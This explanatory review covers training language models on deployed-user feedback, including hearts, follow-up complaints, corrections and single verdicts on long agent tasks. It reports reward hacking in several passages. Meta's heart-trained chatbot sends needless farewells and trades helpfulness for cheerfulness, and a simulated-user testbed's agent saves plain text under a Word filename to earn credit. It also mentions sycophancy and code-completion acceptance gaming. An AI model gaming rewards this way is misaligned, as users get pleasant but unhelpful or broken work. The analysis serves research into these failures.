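Chat logs don't contain matched pairs like two ads that differ only in wording, so Han and colleagues trained their reward model, P[Love], on single messages labelled 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts from 0.1% to 10% to give the model enough of them to learn from.

They chose hearts partly because users who give them are more likely to keep using the chatbot. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These associations are modest. If half of new users normally stay, 8% higher odds means about 52% stay, and a ten-point difference is very large for a reaction that appears on one message in a thousand.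 The association with hearts may also exist because people who like the chatbot give more of them.

P[Love] scored a message that had received a heart higher than one that had not 85% of the time. Meta also used it to score ten earlier versions of its chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the Love rate that Meta had seen in A/B tests.

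Both results are weaker support for training than they look. The 85% comes from comparing messages from different conversations, so a model can do well by recognising that the user is saying goodnight or confiding in a companion. Training requires the harder task of telling apart several responses to the same request. Han and colleagues looked into this by taking a public set of paired answers, randomly discarding one of each pair, and training a reward model on the remainder. It was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs. But because the answers were discarded at random, no kind of question had more good labels than any other. Hearts cluster in certain kinds of conversation, so in live data it will be much harder to separate the effect of the response from that of the request.

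The 0.95 correlation comes from chatbots that Meta had not trained to earn hearts. It justifies using P[Love] to check a release developed for other goals, but it can't show that the score stays accurate for a model trained to raise it.

Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The reward for all three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model, trained on data from paid annotators, and 0.3 to a safety reward model. The versions differed in the weight on P[Love], which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The policy generated four responses to each request, and training used the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Meta compared the three versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

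| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Love reactions per million responses | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Responses with "bye" per million | 7,200 | 20,000 | 28,000 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% lift amounts to 280 more hearts per million responses. The same model said "bye" in 20,800 more responses per million, which is four times the old rate. This happened because users in the training data often left a heart as they finished a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. P[Love] learned the association and the policy exploited it. In one conversation, the user typed gibberish and the aggressive model said goodbye turn after turn. In another example,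 a high-scoring reply to a user's greeting said it had been nice chatting. Both Love-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The farewells are the most visible fault, but they were probably not the main source of the hearts. If the extra farewells earned hearts at twice the normal rate, they would account for only about 21 of the 280. Most of the rest presumably came from the change to a tone that Han and colleagues describe as more positive and "bubbly". The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

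Han and colleagues report that hearts rose by 28% with their aggressive model, but helpfulness fell by 16%. Helpfulness fell by 4% with the moderate model, and safety violations rose with both. These results contradict their introduction, where they write that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". In the abstract, they are more careful and say only that reward hacking makes it necessary to balance the objectives.

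The percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model also uses Bradley–Terry, so its zero point is arbitrary. Adding a constant to every score would change the 16% without changing the responses. The difference in scores is more meaningful. If the published scores are on the original scale, the aggressive model's gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable loss. The moderate model's gap of 0.07 means about 52%, which is a small one. The real losses could be larger, because the policy was also trained to score well on the reward model that produces the helpfulness score.

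The claim is roughly fair for the moderate model's helpfulness. The model's gain in hearts is less certain, with p = 0.034 even when every prompt is treated as independent, and prompts from the same user are not independent.

A more basic limitation is that P[Love] was poor at telling factual responses from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was likely to be useful only for tone and style. It also gave low scores to some correct refusals, since users rarely give a refusal a Love reaction. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Meta relied on the safety reward to compensate. If the coding assistant's maker had trained on hearts in this way, the assistant would have become friendlier, but there would have been no reason to expect fewer double charges. Cheerfulness is a milder fault than the flattery that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update, but in both cases users can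 react well to a response because it is pleasant, even if it is wrong.

Han and colleagues propose counting the Love score only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the two, because a sum lets a response make up for being useless by being charming. Under their proposal, a goodbye would earn a reward only when the conversation really is over. They had not tested this.

### How uneven response rates mislead training

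The farewells are an example of response bias, which occurs when some answers attract more reactions than others for reasons other than quality. Suppose that, for the same kind of question, answer A is plain and right 80% of the time, while answer B is cheerful and right 60% of the time. Suppose also that users react only to right answers, but they react to 0.1% of A's right answers and 0.2% of B's.

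| | Right | Reactions to right answers | Reactions to all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Answer B | 60% | 0.2% | 0.12% |

B wins because it gets 50% more reactions, although it is wrong twice as often. More data would make the company almost certain of the wrong conclusion. After a million showings of each, A has about 800 reactions and B about 1,200, a difference roughly nine times its standard error. B's advantage in the example, a doubled response rate, is the same size as the one "bye" had in Meta's data.

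Ratings are often biased in the opposite direction, because unhappy users are more likely to respond. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose ratings were 34% positive although its estimated true quality was 83%. Dissatisfied users would produce a gap that size if they rated answers between nine and ten times as often as satisfied ones. The paper also gives feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed systems, with some topics getting ten to thirty times as much feedback as others.

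Not all of this harms training. If every answer lost the same fraction of its reactions, their ranking would stay the same. Differences between topics also matter less when training compares several answers to the same request, as Meta's did, provided the reward model has learned to separate the topic from the answer. But a policy can still exploit differences caused by an answer's style.

The company knows only the last column of the table, so it can't correct the figures by dividing by the response rate. That would give 80% for A (0.08% divided by 0.1%) and 60% for B (0.12% divided by 0.2%).

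### Learning from silence

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the information missing from the log. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a reaction such as copying an answer occurs only if the user was both satisfied and inclined to act, neither of which is observed directly. A user who doesn't copy an answer may therefore be dissatisfied but willing to copy a good one, satisfied but not inclined to copy anything, or neither satisfied nor inclined to copy.

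ImplicitRM trains one small network to estimate *p*, the chance that the user is satisfied, and another to estimate *t*, the chance that the user is inclined to act. Both read a language model's internal representation of the request and the answer. From the two estimates it works out how likely it is that a silent user was satisfied:

$$P(\text{satisfied}\mid\text{silent})=\frac{p\,(1-t)}{1-p\,t}$$

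Suppose *p* is 80%. If half of satisfied users copy a certain kind of answer, silence lowers the estimate to 67%. If satisfied users react to it only once in a thousand times, silence leaves the estimate at almost exactly 80%. Treating silence as dislike, as Meta's labels did, would put the estimate at zero in both cases.

The silent example then counts partly as a success and partly as a failure, in these proportions, while every copied answer counts as a full success. The network for *t* learns from the same examples by the same method. The improved estimates then give better proportions, and the process repeats.

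Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the one they would use if they knew what every user thought. The proof assumes that the estimated proportions are correct, but those proportions are most of what a company would want to learn, and reactions alone can't determine them. A reaction rate of 0.08% could come from an answer that is right 80% of the time with a response rate of 0.1%, or from one that is right 40% of the time with a response rate of 0.2%. *p* and *t* are also interchangeable in the formulas, so swapping the two networks would fit the log equally well. Distinguishing satisfaction from willingness to click requires other information, such as what the underlying language model already represents about good answers.

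Morandi and Viswanathan had the same problem with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For each topic, they had to estimate three unknowns (the quality and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users) from two counts (all ratings and positive ratings). In a simulation where the true quality was 62.5%, raw ratings gave 26%, and the statistical models without outside knowledge missed by 22 to 33 points. Adding rough assumptions about response rates, such as that unhappy users respond a few times as often as happy ones, brought the estimate to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. That is precise enough to correct a badly misleading average, but not to detect a gain of a few points from a new checkpoint.

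ImplicitRM did well in its own tests, which were also simulations. Wang and colleagues took three datasets in which every answer has a label, hid most of the labels to imitate users who don't react, and checked the reward model's scores against the full set of labels. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the scores account for.

| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
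|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from not treating silence as dislike, and several older methods also avoid doing so. ImplicitRM scores 0.03 to 0.05 higher than the best of them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of answers with safety labels, R² fell to 0.68 when the researchers stopped the method from allowing that silent users might be satisfied, and to 0.65 when they stopped it from learning different response rates for different answers.

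The better reward model also produced better policies. Wang and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then had another AI model score how safely the trained model responded to harmful requests. On one benchmark it scored 0.93, compared with 0.84 for training that treated a lack of feedback as dislike and 0.91 for the best competing method.

It is hard to say whether this would have helped Meta. The correction mattered most when reactions were rare, but even the lowest reaction rate tested, 10% of satisfied users, was about a hundred times the rate of hearts. In the simulation, the chance of a reaction depended on the true label. A live product also has answers like B, which attract reactions through their tone, but the simulation's description does not mention any.

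A company can get some of the missing information by asking a random sample of users whether the answer worked. If enough of them reply, it can compare their replies with the reactions they left and estimate the response rate separately for plain and cheerful answers. This takes far fewer replies than training a reward model on them would.

It would still rely on the other assumption, that a copy always means approval, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. A heart reaction to a goodbye message would count as proof that the user was satisfied. So would copying a patch, even if the programmer then runs it, finds that customers are still being charged twice, and comes back to complain.

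## Learning from users' corrections and follow-up messages

The programmer might come back and write, "the shop still charges people twice when they use a discount code". If the programmer had instead clicked thumbs-down, the company would learn only that something was wrong with the patch. If the company turns either reaction into one number for the whole rollout, training makes the faulty line and the ten correct lines around it all less probable. But the written complaint identifies the case that fails, and a model given that complaint can often work out which line caused the failure.

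Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much this detail helps models correct answers. They had a model plant a small error in good answers to hard technical questions, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deletes every account. A larger and a smaller model then revised the answers, with or without a message about the error. The table gives the share of errors they fixed.

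| Message to the model | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The smaller model gained 10 points from being told that an error existed and another 21 from being told how to fix it. The larger model found most errors without help, so it had less to gain. The messages were more accurate than most users' complaints because the model that inserted each error also wrote the message about it.

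Corrections are much more common than praise. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. It classed 26.5% as messages that retried an earlier request and gave some feedback, and 1.25% as praise.

### Re-scoring an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn follow-up messages into advantages without a reward model. The model answers a request *x* with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, and the user replies with a message *o*. The same model then reads the request again, with the reply added and an instruction to use this future message as guidance. It doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the old one and computes how probable each token would have been with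 the extra knowledge. The advantage of token *i* is

$$A_i=\log\frac{p_i^{\text{after}}}{p_i^{\text{before}}}$$

where the lower *p* is the token's probability given the request and the answer up to that point, and the upper *p* is its probability when the model has also read *o*. The advantage is positive if the reply makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The table shows the calculation with invented probabilities.

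| Token | Probability before the complaint | Probability after it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.01 |

Nearly all the negative advantage goes to the comma, where the model continued instead of stopping. The words "water is wet" get little because they follow naturally from the comma with or without the complaint. Training makes the comma less likely after YES, so the model is more likely to end its answer there. A single reward of −1 would have given YES the same negative advantage as the comma, even though the user wanted YES.

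This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. The teacher is the same model with the user's reply added to its prompt, so Kleine Buening and colleagues call the method self-distillation. They prove that updating with these advantages has the same effect, on average, as reducing the KL divergence between student and teacher, if the student wrote the answer.

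Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that the advantage tracks how much the user valued the answer. Their argument assumes that the model treats the reply as Bayesian evidence, giving more probability to answers that would have made the reply likely. Under that assumption, the advantage has the wrong sign in the example. People write "I said YES or NO only" after an answer that broke the rule and almost never after a plain YES, so the message is evidence for the answer that broke the rule. The researchers call their assumptions idealised, and the method doesn't need them. It works when the model treats the message as an instruction, so it depends on how well the model interprets what users write.

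If the user's reply has nothing to do with the model's answer, the two probabilities should be almost equal, and they were in the examples that Kleine Buening and colleagues inspected. For example, when a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the advantages were close to zero throughout.

### Results from 14,000 conversations

For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which contained about 50,000 user replies to a model's answer. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had selected these conversations because users expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction in them. The data were off-policy because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, not the models being trained. The standard correction for this requires the token probabilities of the models that wrote the answers. The logs did not include them,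 so Kleine Buening and colleagues trained without the correction.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

On AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, adjusting for length. On IFEval, a program checks whether the model followed explicit instructions. The hard prompts, mostly coding and mathematics, also use an AI judge. Most of the gains are small. Qwen3-8B's gain of 1.1 points on IFEval amounts to six more of about 540 prompts, and the published results have no error margins. Qwen3-4B gained most on AlpacaEval but did worse on the hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that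 smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably.

Copying GPT-4 does not explain the models' improvement, since training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Selecting conversations with feedback helped, but training Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat still raised its AlpacaEval score to 50.7, a gain a little over half the size of the original. Its score on the hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

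These are all benchmark scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not give the trained models to real users or measure whether people complained less often. They tested how the method adapts to individuals only with simulated users. In one test, Qwen3-8B played someone who wanted short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's answers more than 85% of the time. The judge was also Qwen3-8B, given the same description of the user and told to ignore factual correctness. The method can evidently learn a preference quickly when the user states it consistently, but the test did not measure whether the answers were still correct.

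### Scores and hints in OpenClaw-RL

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses follow-ups as a source of both corrections and ordinary rewards, and trains an agent while people are using it. In the main experiments, the agent was OpenClaw, a personal agent that works on the user's own computer. After each of the agent's turns, a separate judge model reads what comes next, such as the user's reply, a test result or an error message.

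For the evaluative signal, the judge votes several times on whether the turn went well (+1), badly (−1) or neither (0), and the majority becomes the reward for the whole turn. For the directive signal, the judge checks whether the reply contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first" rather than "Thanks, looks good", and condenses any correction into a short hint. The model then re-scores its own answer with the hint in the prompt, much as in self-distillation from raw messages. Training adds the two signals with equal weight.

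Condensing the information given to the teacher can matter, because too much of it may make the teacher's guidance worse. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) reports that showing the teacher a complete successful attempt can leave an agent worse than before training. The teacher then favours copying that attempt over making the right decision at the current step.

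Wang and colleagues also guard against extreme updates. From several candidate hints, they choose the one that changes the model's list of likely tokens least, and they cap each difference in log-probability. Their main experiments used a cap of 1, which would make the comma's advantage −1 instead of −3. In a separate experiment with tool use, answers kept getting longer. By the end, half of the answers hit the length limit when the differences weren't capped, and a fifth did when they were.

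In the main experiments, a language model simulated three people who used the agent for school mathematics. A student wanted homework that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted grading of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted comments with warm phrases such as "well done!" Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first reply to suit the user three times in a row.

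| Method | One model shared by all three | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative signal only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive signal only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Written memory (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

The directive signal was the slowest when used alone, even though a correction carries more information than a vote. Wang and colleagues attribute this to frequency, since every scored turn produces a vote but only some produce a hint. How training uses the hint also matters. Their main method adjusts the probabilities of the model's four most likely tokens at each position. When they adjusted only the token the model had generated, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did, the average rose from 10.3 sessions to 31.0.

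Mem0 stores notes about the user and adds them to the prompt, without changing the model. For a single user, this was as fast as training. Training was faster only when the three users shared a model, although it also avoids processing the notes with every request.

None of the three users' wishes concerned whether the mathematics was right. A hundred tokens of padding would have satisfied the teaching assistant, for example. The experiment therefore measured how quickly an agent learns to please people, not whether the homework or the grades were correct.

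Wang and colleagues also trained agents on tasks without users, where the judge read tool outputs and screens. The final result alone provides only one training signal for all the steps of a long task. Adding the judge's votes on individual steps raised the score from 0.19 to 0.25 on tool-assisted mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks in a graphical interface.

### Finished code as the training target

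Programmers often write the correct code themselves instead of only complaining. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent recovers this code from CodeBuddy, its programming assistant, and uses it to train the code-completion model. When the editor requests a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor, then tracks the text between them as the programmer types. Once the programmer changes the surrounding code or moves to another file, the system treats the text now between them as the completion the model should have given.

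This text often runs well past the next useful suggestion, so a language model cuts it down to a piece that a programmer could check in seconds. A verifier removes faulty code, passwords and cases where it is unclear whether the model should have suggested anything. For every ten examples with code, the team included one in which the right suggestion was none at all. It also reduced the number of very short, very long and unusual pieces. Training on the resulting 50,000 examples minimises

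$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P_\theta(\text{final code}\mid\text{code before},\,\text{code after})$$

Over five months, the acceptance rate among developers at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, it was 25.0% for the old model and 37.6% for the new one, so the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's own staff. Meanwhile, the team kept revising how it extracted, filtered and mixed the data, guided partly by online tests. The published figures don't separate the effect of users' corrections from that of the rest of the engineering work.

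A model can raise its acceptance rate by making shorter or fewer suggestions, as Copilot's history shows, although Dong and colleagues call the metric "un-gamifiable". The model learns from Echo's training data to keep suggestions short and sometimes to make none. Acceptance rose by ten percentage points, or 39% in relative terms, while the share of all code that came from the model rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. If suggestions had stayed as frequent and as long, and programmers had produced the same amount of code, the model's share would have risen to about 49%. Programmers were therefore probably seeing fewer or shorter suggestions. They may have preferred this, but the rise in acceptance overstates the increase in the model's share of their work.

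Echo resembles supervised learning more than reinforcement learning, because the model makes no attempts during training and receives no reward. The model's original suggestion does not appear in the formula, so the target is the same whether the programmer repaired the suggestion or ignored it and typed the line by hand.

This choice makes training simpler and more stable. Old logs remain usable because the target doesn't depend on which version of the model was running. The target can also be code that the model would never have written, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model has tried. Training also uses no reward that the model could learn to exploit.

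Echo gives up any measure of better and worse. It treats every target as correct, even a quick hack that the programmer meant to replace later, a risk that Dong and colleagues acknowledge. It also gives no credit to a different solution that works equally well, and it doesn't single out the model's own mistakes. Leaving out those mistakes made training less effective in a chat experiment by Jin and colleagues. They had a model rewrite unsatisfactory answers using the user's feedback, and found that direct preference optimization with the rejected answers included worked better than imitating the rewrites alone. Echo also needs users who can finish the job themselves, and a shop owner who reports a double charge usually can't write the fix.

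### When a follow-up is a new wish

Training on users' corrections could turn one person's taste into a general rule, because some corrections add a preference that the original request didn't mention. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe, gets one with cheese, and then writes that it should be vegan. The first answer was good for the request as written. They used a model to classify whether each piece of feedback from real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Only 47.9% was classified that way, and a human reviewer agreed with most of the model's classifications.

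Self-distillation would make cheese less likely in the next person's recipe. A single update is small, but few users write back to say they were happy with the cheese, so little offsets it. If five people in a hundred want a vegan dish and say so, while the other ninety-five cook dinner without replying, every message about the cheese is a complaint. The same response bias distorted Meta's heart reactions.

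Even identifying feedback is hard. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 to apply 18 categories, such as gratitude, factual error and requests for revision, and found dissatisfaction in 4.4% of the utterances in WildChat's longer conversations. Jin and colleagues' figure of 26.5% comes from the same collection. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 165 of 179 follow-ups. The definitions differ, but the range is so wide that a company can't treat its own count as a plain fact. GPT-4o-mini missed 64% of the feedback that Liu and colleagues had labelled, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Cursor's measure of dissatisfied follow-ups to Composer must also depend on this kind of classification.

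Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because users often praised the model for answering something it should have refused.

### Whether the content of complaints helps

Liu and colleagues next tested whether a model learns more from what a complaint says than from the fact that someone complained. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with access to the complaint or from the original request alone. They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models to imitate the rewrites. The table gives the results for WildChat.

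| Model and benchmark | Rewrites from the request alone | Rewrites that used the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, WildBench | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Training on the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. The vegan recipe shows how this could happen, because it adds a condition that was not in the original request.

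Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judges instead. They took cases in which a model fixed the problem when it saw the feedback but not when it didn't, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare the two revisions. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the repaired answer in 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those from real conversations. It seems to have missed errors that the closely related Flash model could not find without the feedback, and to have favored improvements in style.

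The evidence is convincing for planted errors, where human checks agreed closely with the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the error (kappa was 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). For real conversations, kappa was only 0.24, so the 34% figure is much less certain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did not train any models. They showed that AI judges can miss the benefit of feedback, but not that this explains the losses on WildBench.

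To build the WildFeedback dataset, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise what each dissatisfied user wanted and use that summary to write a new answer to the original request. They paired the new answers with the ones users had disliked, which gave 20,281 comparisons. Training on these comparisons raised the Phi 3 model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 15.4% to 32.4%. But Phi 3 reached 30.5% when it learned from GPT-4's answers to UltraFeedback, a set of prompts with no user feedback, so most of the improvement came from GPT-4. Users' feedback made a bigger difference when Qwen 2 wrote its own training answers. Its win rate was 36.1% with WildFeedback and 29.2% with UltraFeedback.

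Shi and colleagues also tested their models on held-out conversations. A Llama 3 model trained on WildFeedback beat one trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%. When the judge was given the users' preferences, the WildFeedback model's win rate rose to 50.8%. This fits the argument that judges undervalue feedback they can't see, although a judge given users' preferences will naturally favour a model trained to satisfy such preferences.

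Jin and colleagues' results also depended heavily on parts of the method other than the feedback itself. Their original Llama model beat ChatGPT's logged answers in 32.5% of comparisons. Training on rewrites raised this to 46.3% when the rewriting model was not given the user's feedback and to 52.0% when it was, so feedback accounted for 5.7 points of the 19.5-point gain. Filtering made a larger difference. In a separate comparison, training with feedback raised the win rate by 23.4 points when a reward model had removed poor examples, but by only 2.5 points without the filter. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to low-quality requests, harmful feedback and feedback that contradicted the user's original request.

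The maker of the coding assistant can filter follow-ups more precisely by checking whether the first request, read on its own, already called for what the user now wants. A request to stop double charges covers purchases made with a discount code, so a complaint that those are still charged twice marks an error and belongs in the training data. If the shop owner next asks for an apology email to the affected customers, which the first request didn't cover, the company can save that preference in its notes on the shop owner, where it won't affect other users.

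## Training when feedback is late or scarce

Longer jobs give a company much less to learn from than short ones. A complaint about a double charge arrives soon after the patch and concerns only eleven lines. But suppose the shop owner asks the coding assistant to move the shop to a new payment provider. The assistant works overnight and takes 150 steps, reading files, editing code and running commands. The next afternoon the owner tries the result and says whether it works. Nobody asks for the same job twice, so the company gets one attempt and one verdict. Cursor expects more of its feedback to be like this as its agents do longer work.

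If a success earns a reward of 1 and such jobs succeed 60% of the time, a single success has an advantage of 0.4. Training then makes all 150 steps of the job more probable, including an edit that broke the checkout page, which the assistant had to undo an hour later.

Developers who train in simulation avoid much of this by making several attempts at the same task. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method, gives attempt *k* the advantage

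$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where *r̄* is the average reward of the group of attempts and σ is its standard deviation. If two of four attempts succeed, both are 0.5, so the successes get +1 and the failures −1. Steps that all four attempts share roughly cancel out. If only the successful attempts tried a purchase with a discount code, training strengthens that check. With one attempt, the average is that attempt's own reward, so the numerator is zero whether the job succeeded or failed.

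A company can still compare attempts at different jobs, but it needs many jobs to do so. If trying a purchase as a check raises the success rate from 55% to 65%, detecting the improvement by the usual standards takes about 370 jobs with the check and 370 without it. One shop owner who assigns five long jobs a week would take just under three years to provide that many, while ten thousand such owners would take a few hours. Getting only one verdict per job is therefore mainly a problem for small products and for models that adapt to a single customer.

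Delay also makes training harder because the model has changed by the time feedback arrives. At Composer's pace of one new version every five hours, feedback that takes a week to arrive is about a model more than thirty versions old. The standard correction for old data weights each output by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, but this ratio can become unmanageable for long outputs. If the new model makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1% more probable, the ratio for the whole output is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Developers therefore usually correct each token separately and cap the effect of any one ratio.

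In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can learn from single attempts at a task and from old records. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 scenarios in which an attacker tries to talk it out of its instructions, and reused each record for several updates. This helped until the records were about 25 updates old, after which it made training unstable. The share of attacks the model resisted rose from 27% to 44% with REINFORCE++, which compares rewards across different tasks, and to 75% with self-distillation. A model can evidently learn a good deal from single attempts, although in this study a program judged each attempt immediately and no user was involved.

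### Extra attempts in saved copies

An assistant can make more attempts at a task in private, even though the user judges only one. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEAL, a testbed for this situation. It has 1,800 research tasks, such as checking a paper's claims against its code, and 2,000 office tasks, such as producing a workbook from a company's spreadsheets. The agent works through the tasks in order. For each one, it delivers one result and receives one score between 0 and 1 with a written comment.

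The Self-Rewarded Exploration method saves a copy of the files before the agent starts. After the verdict, the agent makes seven more attempts in fresh copies, without seeing the user's comment. A frozen copy of the original model turns the request, the delivered result and the verdict into a list of 4 to 12 criteria. It then scores each new attempt against the list three times, and GRPO uses the median.

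In one task, the agent had to audit a claim that a quantum-computing package was up to 900 times faster than its rivals. Its analysis drifted to other experiments and scored 0.30. The comment listed the omissions, the frozen model turned them into criteria, and one of the seven new attempts met most of them. The model gave that attempt the highest score, 0.75, and the user would have given it 0.90.

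The user's own score stays out of the group because the model scores more generously. If the user gives the delivered result 0.5 and the model gives seven equally good attempts 0.7, the delivered result looks like the worst of the eight. Within the group of seven, the generosity cancels out. Tan and colleagues write the model's score for an attempt τ as

$$\hat R(\tau)=R(\tau)+b+e(\tau),\qquad |e(\tau)|\le\varepsilon$$

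where *R* is the score the user would have given, *b* is the shared generosity and *e* is an error specific to the attempt. Subtracting the group's average removes *b*. Choosing the attempt with the highest model score then costs at most 2ε compared with choosing the best one, so extra attempts pay off if they raise the best available score by more than that. On 100 research tasks, the average attempt was worth 29.9 points out of 100 and the best of seven 60.1. The attempt that the model ranked first was worth 50.2 when the model had the user's verdict and 44.1 when it did not.

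The table gives results for a small Gemma 4 model after the research tasks. The external benchmark uses programs, not a simulated user, to check 80 other research tasks.

| Training | New DEAL tasks | External benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 35.4 |
| Self-distillation on seven extra attempts | 26.1 | 35.4 |
| Delivered attempts only (REINFORCE++) | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Delivered attempts only, twice the updates | 38.4 | 37.4 |
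| Three extra attempts | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Five extra attempts | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Seven extra attempts, no user verdict | 37.4 | 37.3 |
| Seven extra attempts with user verdict | 41.2 | 38.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the delivered attempts produced 15.7 of the 19.9 points gained. On DEAL, the new method did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning when the model made three or five extra attempts. With seven extra attempts, the user's verdict added 3.8 points. Self-distillation was the best method in Fallah and colleagues' experiment but came last here among the methods that change the weights, so its advantage does not carry over to every kind of task.

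DEAL simulates its users with a larger Gemma model, which scored each result against a hidden list of criteria and wrote comments based on it. These comments were therefore more precise than most people's would be. The same model judged the new DEAL tasks, so the external benchmark is more independent evidence. The gain there was about three points, and about two in a second run with the tasks in a different order. In an early version, the agent learned to save plain text under a Word file name, and the simulated user gave partial credit for a document that a real person could not have opened. Tan and colleagues then gave any invalid file a score of zero.

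The method also assumes that the company can copy the situation. A folder of spreadsheets is easy to copy, but a live shop is harder because a second attempt might charge a customer or email a supplier. A copy without the payment provider would be safe, but it could fail to reproduce the fault that made the owner reject the work.

### Repairing the day's failures overnight

Extra attempts teach little when they all fail, because every reward and every advantage is then 0. *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Luna, repair the failures while the user is away. The stronger model first rewrites whole attempts to correct them. The system runs the corrected attempts from the original starting point, keeps those that pass its checks, and trains the agent to imitate them.

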